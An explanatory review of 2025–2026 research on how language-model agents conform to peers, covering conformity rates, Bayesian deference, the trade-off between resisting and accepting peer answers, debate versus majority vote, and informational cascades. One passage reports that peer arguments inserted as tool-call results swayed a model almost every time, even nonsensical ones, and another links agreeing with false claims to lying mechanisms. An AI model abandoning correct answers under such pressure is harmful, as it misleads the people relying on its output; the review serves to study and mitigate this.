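In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Four peers all gave the same answer without reasons. The questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test; GPQA, a set of hard science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for facts without offering options.

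| Questions | Right alone, switched to the peers' wrong answer | Wrong alone, switched to the peers' correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 71.0% | 94.3% |

In 84–89% of the cases where a model abandoned a correct answer, it switched to the one its peers had named. On MMLU, the share of cases in which a model adopted its peers' wrong answer ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%, depending on the model.

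On all three tests, models accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, as one would hope, since a model is usually less sure of an answer it got wrong.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reached the opposite conclusion with four smaller models and six scripted peers. In their baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six agreed on a wrong answer instead, the share of correct answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six agreed on the right answer, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

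Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. Their baseline also accounts for some of the asymmetry. Three peers in the baseline already support the right answer, so making the group unanimously right adds only three more, while making it unanimously wrong removes those three and has all six give the same wrong answer. The rates under unanimous peers, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer to each other than the two increases are. Some of the flips also had little to do with peer agreement, because models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said they were unsure.

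The results of Hao and colleagues are also evidence against a general rule. When at least one peer was right, agents adopted correct answers more readily than wrong ones. In a controlled test with four peers, accuracy was 5.6% if none was right, 14.0% if one was, 61.2% if two were and 89.2% if three were. In ordinary debates, a shortage of correct peers may be the bigger obstacle to correction. Of 1,811 agents that had a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone, nearly half had no peer with the right one.

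### How much deference is right

Whether an agent should yield depends on how sure it was, how reliable its peers are, and whether they reached their answers independently. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and k peers disagree. If each peer is right with probability r and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × ((1 − r) / r)ᵏ

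The agent starts at odds of 9 to 1 that its answer is right. Five dissenters who are each right 60% of the time reduce the odds to 9 × (2/3)⁵, or 1.19, so the agent should still favour its own answer, with a confidence of 54%. If each dissenter is right 70% of the time, the odds fall to 0.13 and its confidence should fall to about 12%. The agent should switch to the five dissenters' answer only if each of them is right more than about 61% of the time.

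Independence matters just as much. If one peer worked out an answer and the other four copied it, the agent has met one piece of evidence, not five. Peers that run on the same model or read the same document fall somewhere in between. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for this. If errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance and a correlation of ρ, then k sources are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Votes don't follow a normal distribution, so applying the formula to them gives only a rough guide:

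| The five dissenters | Worth how many independent peers | Agent's confidence if each is 60% reliable | Agent's confidence if each is 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 54% | 12% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 2.8 | 74% | 46% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.7 | 82% | 69% |
| Copies of one answer | 1 | 86% | 79% |

With peers who are 70% reliable, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to reverse the verdict. An agent can also discount its peers' agreement too much. If several peers read the same document separately, the later readings still add a little information, and an agent that counts them all as one loses that information.

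A simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that correlated errors can make a unanimous verdict much less reliable. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, all of them will be wrong on about one question in 20 million. When the factors behind their errors had a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong on about 1.5% of questions.

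An agent has more reason to yield to its peers when a question has more than two options. Suppose there are four, and a mistaken peer is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong ones. Five independent peers are then unlikely to agree on the same mistake. If all five do agree on a different answer, an agent that was 90% sure of its own should drop to about 1%, even if each peer is only 60% reliable. Real mistakes cluster on popular misconceptions, so this calculation overstates how much confidence the agent should lose. Still, a flip in a multiple-choice experiment isn't necessarily foolish, because the model isn't told that a researcher scripted its peers. Flips that depend on something irrelevant to who is right are clearer evidence of conformity.

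### Labels and allies

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, looked for this kind of evidence in 12 open-weight models. They told each model that it belonged to a group, then showed it seven peers labelled as members of the same group or a different one. The labels were either meaningful, such as "AI assistant" and "human participant", or arbitrary, such as Group Blue and Group Green. The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own.

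Without labels, models adopted their peers' unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table gives the averages with labels, including versions where one peer, an ally, gave the correct answer.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

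The arbitrary labels increased resistance the most. Models in Group Blue followed a wrong majority from Group Green only 4.2% of the time, although a group's colour has no bearing on who is right. This resistance made the models more accurate because every majority in the experiment was wrong. But a model that ignores another group because of its colour may also ignore that group's correct answers.

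Labels that named a model family are even harder to justify. Agreement among copies of one model should count for less, not more. Yet models followed a wrong majority from their own family 16.4% of the time and one labelled as GPT models only 6.9% of the time. (The drop from 13.3% to 6.9% was statistically significant, but the rise to 16.4% was not.)

Credentials had a similar influence. Models adopted their peers' wrong answer 19.6% of the time when the peers were labeled "safety-aligned" and 6.2% of the time when they were labeled as not safety-aligned. Qu and colleagues gave some peers titles such as "team leader" or "research director". Raising the number of titled peers from one to five made models switch to their answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong.

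A single ally greatly reduced conformity among Asch's students, so the ally results in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues are surprising. A correct ally from the majority's own group made no difference, and one from the opposite group strengthened whatever effect the majority already had, pushing models further towards the wrong answer.

Other experiments found that allies do help. Hussain and Nielbo found that a correct peer in an otherwise wrong group lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) reports a much larger effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which gave up 75.75% of its correct answers when all three peers were wrong but only 5.25% when one of the three was right. The size of the majority may partly explain why this result differs from that of Soffer and colleagues. Wrong peers outnumbered the ally by two to one in Kumarappan and Mujoo's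 experiment and by six to one in Soffer and colleagues' experiment.

### Explanations for yielding

One common explanation is that developers train models to please people. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it with human ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this explanation by comparing tuned models from four families with their untuned versions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the untuned models gave up correct answers at least as often as the tuned ones, so models can do this without such tuning.

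The tuned and untuned versions may yield for different reasons. An untuned model simply continues a text, and after three statements that the answer is A, another A is a likely continuation. But Soffer and colleagues give another reason to doubt that models yield from a tendency to please, which is that ratings reward a model for agreeing with the user, not with other agents. That tendency also can't explain why models yield less to peers labeled Group Green than to peers with no label.

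A second explanation is that models are swayed by the existence of a majority as well as by its arguments. When Llama-3.1-8B read three anonymous arguments for a wrong answer, it gave up 35.75% of its correct answers. When Kumarappan and Mujoo added a sentence saying that all three perspectives agreed, the rate rose to 81.0%, even though this was already clear from the arguments.

How often the arguments worked also depended on where they appeared. They persuaded Llama 75.75% of the time in a user's message, 97.75% when the software presented them as the model's own earlier output, and 98.0% when they appeared as the result of a tool call. Even deliberately weak arguments, which the researchers describe as almost nonsensical, succeeded 99.75% of the time as a tool result. Developers who pass peers' answers through tool calls may therefore give those answers far more weight than they intend.

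Uncertainty also explains much of this conformity. Hussain and Nielbo found that, across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models conformed much more in subjects where they were less accurate (a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity). Some correct first answers are also lucky guesses, which a model should be willing to drop. To filter out some of these guesses, they looked separately at answers that the model had kept when a single wrong peer disagreed. Four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU, compared with 73.4% of the rest. Lucky guesses therefore account for some of the flips but not all.

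Conformity on MMLU fell from 22.8% to 18.6% when peers claimed to be certain, and rose slightly, to 24.9%, when they gave a one-line reason. The models seem to have been somewhat persuaded by reasons but not by claims of certainty.

### What happens inside the model

Kumarappan and Mujoo looked for where peer pressure takes effect by copying Llama's internal activity from a run without peers into a run with them, one at a time for each of its 32 layers. Copying it at layer 18 or later restored about 96% of the probability the correct answer had lost, while copying it at layer 12 or earlier had no effect. The damage therefore happens between about layers 14 and 18. Further tests suggested that peer pressure mainly weakens the activity that normally supports the correct answer, rather than switching on a separate mechanism for agreeing.

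A model may still work out part of the correct answer while it states the wrong one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions with a hidden intermediate step. For example, to name the country where a person was born, a model may first have to identify the city. Nobody in the conversation mentions the city, so any trace of it must come from the model's own processing.

Three scripted peers then gave a wrong answer. Ni and Zou used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to look for the hidden step in the models that had given in. A score of zero meant the step was no more visible than an unrelated name. The average score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. When they strengthened the hidden step, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated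 name. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in the other two models.

This suggests that some agents join a consensus without having worked out the problem differently, so their agreement adds little evidence. Ni and Zou stress that the finding does not show that the model still believes its first answer.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, many of the components that mattered most when a model agreed with a user's false claim also mattered when it lied. The same may not hold for teams, given how differently models treat users and peers.

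A model's own explanation for conforming is less informative. Weng and colleagues asked two models why they had gone along with their peers. Llama3-70B reported being influenced in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260.

### Why most remedies make agents worse listeners

Researchers have mostly judged remedies by whether they stop agents from adopting wrong answers. Hussain and Nielbo also measured the remedies' effects when the peers are right. The table shows the changes on MMLU, in percentage points, for five of the six remedies they tested.

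| Remedy | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Add a peer who gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Tell the model it is an independent thinker | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Ask it to reflect on its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Tell it to change its answer only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Ask it to reason step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Every remedy that significantly raised resistance also lowered receptivity, except step-by-step reasoning. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted the two against each other, the remedies that asked for an immediate answer fell close to a downward-sloping line, which they call a frontier. Each of these remedies moves a model along the line, towards more resistance and less receptivity, but none moves it above the line. The same trade-off appeared within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two tests,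 which is stronger evidence than a line through six averages.

This can make a remedy harmful even when it reduces conformity. Reflection saves 7.9 correct answers per 100 cases in which the agent is right and its peers are all wrong, but loses 15.3 per 100 cases in which the agent is wrong and its peers are all right. It therefore raises accuracy only if the first situation is almost twice as common as the second, and the first is usually much rarer. If five agents are independent and each is right 80% of the time on a two-option question, an agent that disagrees with the other four is 64 times as likely to be wrong as right. Resisting peers helps mainly on questions that most of the team gets wrong.

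Qu and colleagues found the same problem with different models. Asking models to reflect reduced how often unanimous wrong peers misled them, from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also reduced how often unanimous correct peers corrected them, from 52.7% to 33.4%.

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, explains why it is hard to block only the harmful changes. A change is harmful exactly when the first answer was correct, so a filter has to separate correct first answers from wrong ones. Hu tested how well a model's stated confidence, output probabilities and internal activity could do this. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One filter blocked about 95% of harmful changes, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones.

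Self-knowledge is still useful. A signal that scores 0.89 is far better than guessing, and an agent that knows when it is unsure can better judge when to yield. But a filter that relies only on what the agent already knows will always make some mistakes.

### Remedies that add information

To improve both resistance and receptivity, an agent needs new evidence about which answer is right. Step-by-step reasoning can provide it if the agent can work out the answer for itself. In the 20 MMLU subjects where that is usually possible, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it did not significantly change either. On GPQA, where the models were right only 36.9% of the time, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0, probably because so many of the derivations were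 wrong.

Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the pattern across the three tests, which weakens the result, although a rater who knew nothing about the study divided 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The gain in receptivity was also barely distinguishable from zero. The result doesn't always hold, since Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made their smaller models less willing to accept corrections.

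Looking up a fact, running a program or checking a proof should work better, because these checks don't depend on the agent's ability to derive the answer. They also expose the agent's mistakes as readily as its peers'. Hussain and Nielbo expect external checks to beat the frontier but didn't test them. The closest evidence comes from Singh and Pawar's study of a financial pipeline, where a program with the correct figures kept most planted errors out of the final report. A team without such a source still faces the trade-off.

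Other precautions look promising but have not been tested to see whether agents still accept valid corrections. When Ni and Zou hid models' earlier answers from them, the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in rose from 8% to 89%, and two of the other three models also gave in more often. Keeping the earlier answer visible is an easy way to make an agent more resistant, but it may also make the agent keep wrong answers.

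A correct dissenter helps in most of the experiments, but a designer can't appoint one without knowing the answer. A devil's advocate is not a substitute. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer did not clearly help agents resist pressure from their peers.

Making the peers more independent is easier. Hu found that models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when they were divided. A team whose members make different mistakes will be unanimously wrong less often. Soffer and colleagues recommend having every agent commit to an answer before it sees any others. Agents can still conform later, but the software can compare the final consensus with their original answers, which no peer has influenced.

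## What debate between agents adds to a vote

Once every agent has given an answer, a few lines of code can count the votes. Debating after that point is worth the extra computation only if the final vote is right more often than a vote taken before the debate.

Many experiments follow a procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They hoped that agents would correct each other's mistakes by comparing their reasoning, and they reported better results on arithmetic and strategic reasoning. As Wynn, Satija and Hadfield describe the procedure in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a prompt in each round after the first tells the agents to treat each other's answers and reasoning as advice, and software takes a majority vote after the last round.

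A debate of this kind therefore includes a vote. If the debate beats a single agent, the improvement may come from counting several answers rather than from the discussion.

### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. Whenever an agent reads an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's count.

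Let A be the total of an agent's counts and p its belief in the right answer, so that its count for the right answer is Ap. The agent reads n answers, including its own last one, and C of them are right. Its new belief is

p′ = (Ap + C) / (A + n)

Each answer is right with a probability equal to its author's belief. The expected value of C is therefore nm, where m is the average belief of the n authors. If m = p, then

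E[p′] = (Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

The belief may rise or fall in any round, but its expected value stays the same. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

The condition m = p holds when identical agents all read one another. Take five agents, each with counts of 3 and 2:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | Each agent's new belief | Chance that a new vote is right |
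|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 0.6, but the vote's accuracy falls slightly, from 68.3% before the round to 66.7% after it. All five agents have read the same answers, so their errors are no longer independent.

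The model's agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a sound proof influences them no more than a flawed one. This is the model's weak point, because debate was supposed to help by letting good arguments persuade agents. The theorem shows what follows if agents can't tell good arguments from bad ones, but it doesn't show whether real agents can.

A theorem by Hu, Tan and colleagues, also from 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion, that debate can beat the initial vote if two assumptions hold. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain these assumptions in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. The first is that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative, and the second is that agents weight each response by how well it fits. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether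 agents can recognise a good response.

### Testing debate against the vote

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

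Most of the gap for Qwen comes from 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote scored 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote was still about 2.5 points ahead on those six.

They also tested whether individual agents' accuracy stays constant from one round to the next. From a given point in a debate about formal logic, they ran the next round five times and averaged the results. In six such comparisons, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 percentage points, which is close to no change.

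The evidence from whole debates is weaker. Accuracy was mostly flat over five rounds, but Qwen's score on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The reported scores also seem to start after the agents have read each other's answers once. Qwen's first arithmetic score is 54.0%, but it scored 81.4% alone. If the scores do start there, the largest change came before the flat stretch and lowered accuracy.

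Grading errors may explain part of debate's early success. On a set of school maths problems, Choi and colleagues first extracted the final answers from the agents' text using Du and colleagues' method. Debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format that software could read reliably, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

A newer comparison by Yoa and colleagues gives mixed results. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of 500 maths problems, one agent scored 80.0%, a vote over seven answers scored 86.4%, and a debate among three agents scored 74.8%. With GPT-4.1-mini on a harder set, debate scored 86.4% and the vote 84.7%. In both tests, debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote.

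### What moves belief towards the truth or away from it

Debate stops being neutral in the model when an agent's peers are more or less accurate than it is. The expected belief is then

E[p′] = p + n(m − p) / (A + n)

If an agent has a belief of 0.8 and a total count of 5, reading five answers from agents whose beliefs average 0.6 will lower its belief to 0.7, on average. Weak agents gain from strong ones in the same way, so mixing models in a team may make its worst members better and its best members worse.

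Confidence can also change what agents come to believe. Suppose three of the five answers in the earlier example are right, but agents give more weight to confident answers. If the agents that are right are the confident ones and their answers count double, each agent's belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to (3 + 6) / (5 + 6 + 2), or 0.69. If wrong answers count double instead, it falls to (3 + 3) / (5 + 3 + 4), or 0.5.

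Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that belief in the right answer rises on average if confidence tracks correctness and agents weight answers by it. Language models are often overconfident, so they trained two small models to state their confidence accurately on a scale from 0 to 10 and to use the confidence of others. On average over six benchmarks, the results were:

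| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |

The vote seems to have used the untrained models, so the last two rows differ in training as well as debate. A better comparison is with models trained to pick the best answer but not rewarded for accurate confidence. When both kinds of debate started from a more varied set of answers, adding confidence raised the average by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

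To get that varied start, Zhu and colleagues generated ten answers and kept the five that differed most. This raised the chance that at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But the procedure generates twice as many answers as the vote did, and keeping the five most varied can hide useful evidence, such as eight of the ten answers agreeing.

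### Training agents to judge arguments

An agent may also judge the arguments it reads. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this to the model by letting an agent contribute counts of its own after each round. If it adds b counts and an expected share q of them goes to the right answer, the expected change in its belief, when its peers are as accurate as it is, is

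b(q − p) / (A + b + n)

The change is positive if the agent's judgement favours the right answer more than its current belief does, and negative if it favours that answer less. The change shrinks each round because A keeps growing. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the vote. Liu and colleagues therefore expect any gain from debate to come early, after which accuracy levels off or falls. On three of their four maths tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell.

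They trained models by showing them two of their own solutions to a problem, usually with different answers, and rewarding them for reaching the right one. They then ran debates with five agents and a single round of discussion. The table shows how far the debate's accuracy was above or below that of the same agents' initial vote, in percentage points:

| Model | After ordinary training in maths | After training on conflicting solutions |
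|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +4.9 |

This comparison is fairer because the same trained agents voted and debated. It suggests that models can learn to get more out of a discussion. However, the debate called the model ten times per question and the vote only five. A vote over 32 answers from the trained Qwen3-8B (four on one of the tests) scored 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for the debate. That vote used many more calls than the debate, and Liu and colleagues don't report a vote with exactly ten calls.

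### Right answers recovered and lost

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the effect of a debate into three parts:

gain over the vote = answers recovered + answers newly found − answers lost

A debate can recover a correct answer that some agent had at the start but that was outvoted, or find one that no agent had. It can also lose a correct answer that won the initial vote. If all the agents start with the same answer, there is no outvoted answer to recover, so the debate can only find a new correct answer or lose the one they had.

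In one of their experiments, four agents based on Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions. The initial vote was right on 72.3% of them, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%, so debate could have gained up to 11.7 points just by recovering answers that the agents already had. After five rounds, the vote was right on 76.3%. But at least one agent was right on only 76.3% too, so when the vote was wrong, no agent still had the right answer for further discussion or a judge to recover.

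A more direct test compared ordinary debates among four agents with a vote over 20 answers. Averaged over eight benchmarks, debate scored 3.2 points higher than the vote with Qwen3-4B and 1.9 points higher with OLMo-3-7B. Most of Qwen's lead comes from one benchmark of 60 questions about moral judgement, where debate scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. Without that benchmark, Qwen's lead is 0.8 points.

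Zhao and colleagues did better by making the agents more varied. They created many slightly altered copies of a model and chose four that tended to solve different questions. In repeated runs, this improved on ordinary debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points. They also tested whether the judge that picked the final answer in these debates accounted for all of the improvement over a vote. With the judge but no discussion, average accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.5%, while after three rounds of discussion it reached 78.5%.

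One experiment tested the effect of arguments separately, using real arguments for right and wrong answers, matched in length and with every mention of the answer removed. Language models favoured the right answer more after reading the argument for it than after reading an argument for a wrong one. So they respond to what an argument contains, which the counting model ignores. But a gullible agent that followed any argument would show the same pattern. To show that truth has an advantage, an experiment would have to find that good arguments move agents towards right answers more than bad arguments move them towards wrong ones.

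### Debates that make the group less accurate

Wynn and colleagues ran debates among three agents on three tests, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Compared with an initial vote, two rounds of debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases. On the common-sense test, all ten combinations got worse. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, came when one Llama agent debated two weaker Mistral agents on general-knowledge questions. The largest gain was 5.6 points, in a team with one agent of each kind. Many of the smaller differences could be noise, since each case had five runs of only 100 questions.

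Agents in these debates changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it. Some agents that kept a right answer in the first round of discussion gave it up in the second. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong. The study had no control in which agents reconsidered alone, so some of the changes may not have been caused by peers.

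Larger models had similar trouble. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran debates of up to five rounds with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked at debates in which the agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right. On common-sense questions, 80–86% of such debates between two agents failed to end with both agents right. With three agents, the failure rate was 43–52%. These rates include debates that ended in disagreement, so they overstate how often a wrong answer won.

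Yao and colleagues also had another model score how much each agent copied its peers without reasoning independently. Agents with higher scores abandoned right answers much more often (a correlation of 0.90). The two measures overlap, though, because an agent that switches to a peer's answer will often look like it is copying.

Their experiments with instructions are better evidence that agreeableness does harm. They told agents to behave in one of eight ways, from a "troublemaker" that thinks independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. The worst teams usually consisted entirely of very agreeable agents, and the best often mixed agreeable and independent agents. On one test, the best and worst pairings of Qwen and Llama differed by 5.9 points. They picked the best of as many as 81 combinations using the same questions they scored it on, so its advantage is probably partly luck.

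There is less evidence that agents defer to peers because those peers sound confident. Yao and colleagues list this as a likely cause of bad agreement but don't measure it. Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent calmly gave a true answer and another argued emotionally and confidently for a false one. The model judging them often chose the false answer. But Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who merely claimed to be certain were slightly less influential than peers who didn't. Persuasive writing may therefore matter more than a claim of certainty.

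### When a plain vote is better

A vote is the better default when a question has a short answer that software can count and the right answer is usually the most common one. It uses fewer tokens than a debate, and no agent can talk another out of a correct answer. Using the extra tokens for more votes is a reasonable alternative to debate, though more votes won't help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

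Debate adds more to a vote when the right answer often starts in the minority and agents can recognise it once they see it. It therefore suits proofs that agents can check step by step better than facts that none of them can look up. Debate may also help with reports and other long texts, which are hard to put to a vote, but there is little evidence of this. When Choi and colleagues had agents discuss summaries of 30 news articles, the quality scores barely changed.

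Designers can also save debate for the questions that need it. Yoa and colleagues start with one agent and consult others only if the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer suggest uncertainty. On the 500 maths problems, this method scored 87.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, about the same as the vote over seven answers, using roughly a fifth of the tokens. It can't catch the first agent's confident errors. Even when the model assigned a probability of at least 99% to every word in its answer, the answer was wrong about one time in seven.

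Some questions have no agreed answer, so accuracy can't be used to judge whether a debate helped. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated more than 2,500 debates on five contentious topics. Agents that began neutral tended to move towards the larger group or more intelligent agents. On such topics, a designer can influence the conclusion by choosing which agents take part. Collecting each agent's opinion before the debate preserves differences that the discussion might erase, but it doesn't remove the designer's influence.

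## How a group settles on a wrong answer

A group can settle on a wrong answer even if no agent gives way to social pressure. In an informational cascade, agents choose one after another, and the first few choices outweigh later agents' own evidence. In a hidden profile, the shared facts favour a wrong option, and only individual members have the facts that reveal the right one. In both cases, each agent may be reasoning correctly from the information it has.

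### How a line of careful agents goes wrong

The economists Abhijit Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described informational cascades in 1992. Suppose a long line of agents must choose in turn between options A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each agent has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right option two times in three. It can also see what earlier agents chose, but not their evidence. If what it knows favors neither option, it follows its own evidence.

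The first agent has only its own evidence, so its choice reveals that evidence. The second agent's choice does too, because if its evidence contradicts the first choice, the two cancel out and it follows its own. Now suppose both choose A. Each piece of evidence for A doubles the odds, so the third agent starts from odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A. If its own evidence points to B, the odds fall to 2 to 1, which still favours A, so it will choose A whatever its evidence is.

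The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third agent's choice and faces the same decision, as does every agent after it. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) gives the general rule that once one option leads by two, agents ignore their own evidence and their choices add no useful information to the record.

To find how often this goes wrong, take the agents in pairs. The first two are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they split, their evidence cancels out, and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the line locks onto the wrong answer is

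(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%

After ten agents, only 1.7% of lines are still unsettled. However long the line, it is about as accurate as a majority vote of five independent agents, which would be right 79.0% of the time. A majority vote of 101 independent agents would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so nearly all the evidence in a line of that length goes unused.

The result depends somewhat on what undecided agents do. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), they toss a coin. A second choice of A is then weaker evidence, because it may have come from the coin, and the share of lines that settle on the wrong answer rises to 2/7, or about 29%.

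Every agent in the line reasons correctly. The choices that start a cascade justify 80% confidence, and the cascade is right 80% of the time. Later agents would be right 67% of the time alone, so they do better by following. The problem is that an agent that follows the others doesn't reveal its own evidence to the agents after it. In conformity, an agent instead gives its peers' answers more weight than they deserve.

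### Language models in the sequential game

Experiments close to this game suggest that models often start cascades late because they trust their own evidence too much. In *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), language models played people deciding whether to buy a new car. Each agent saw what earlier buyers had done and received a private message of known reliability. Compared with Bayes' rule, the models reacted too weakly to messages that agreed with their existing belief and too strongly to messages that contradicted it. They therefore needed stronger evidence from earlier buyers before ignoring their own message.

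Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had agents play a trading game that other economists had run with financial professionals. Each agent gets a signal about an asset's value that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or wait. The price moves after every trade, so the game is more complicated than one where agents simply choose in turn. In one version the price moves too slowly, so an agent can sometimes profit by following earlier trades instead of its own signal.

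The agents, which averaged the answers of four older models, had an opportunity to follow the herd in 36.6% of their decisions and never took it. In one case, the price was about 62 and most earlier traders had bought. Even given a bad signal, the asset's expected value was 83, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued it at 30 from the signal alone and sold. With extra guidance on maximising profit, agents followed the herd in 47.4% of decisions, so they could use the trading history when prompted to.

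People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to overweight their private information, according to *Learning Through Imitation* (2026). Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, similarly found that models playing households and company bosses gave individual signals much more weight than aggregate ones. An agent that follows its own evidence when it should follow the crowd is more likely to be wrong, but its choice helps the group by giving later agents new information.

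Agents may also learn little from watching each other. In one controlled environment in *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), a simple algorithm improved by observing its peers, but none of the language models did. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents that follow a Bayesian procedure will herd after a finite number of steps, but the experiments show that models often don't follow such a procedure on their own.

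### Cascades driven by a popularity count

One large experiment found the opposite, with models following the crowd more than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a well-known study in which people in separate online markets chose among unfamiliar songs. In the new version, agents acted one at a time. Each saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended any number of them. Each of the 13 models tested supplied all the agents in its own set of markets.

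For each model, agents in one world saw only the song titles. In eight others they also saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in another eight they saw these counts with the most recommended songs listed first. Taste has no right answer, so Hashemi and colleagues compared the songs' popularity in each of these worlds with their popularity in the world without counts.

Random halves of the same population of agents favoured almost exactly the same songs when they saw no popularity counts, but parallel groups that saw the counts produced different hits. For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. This was true of all 13 models when the list was sorted by popularity.

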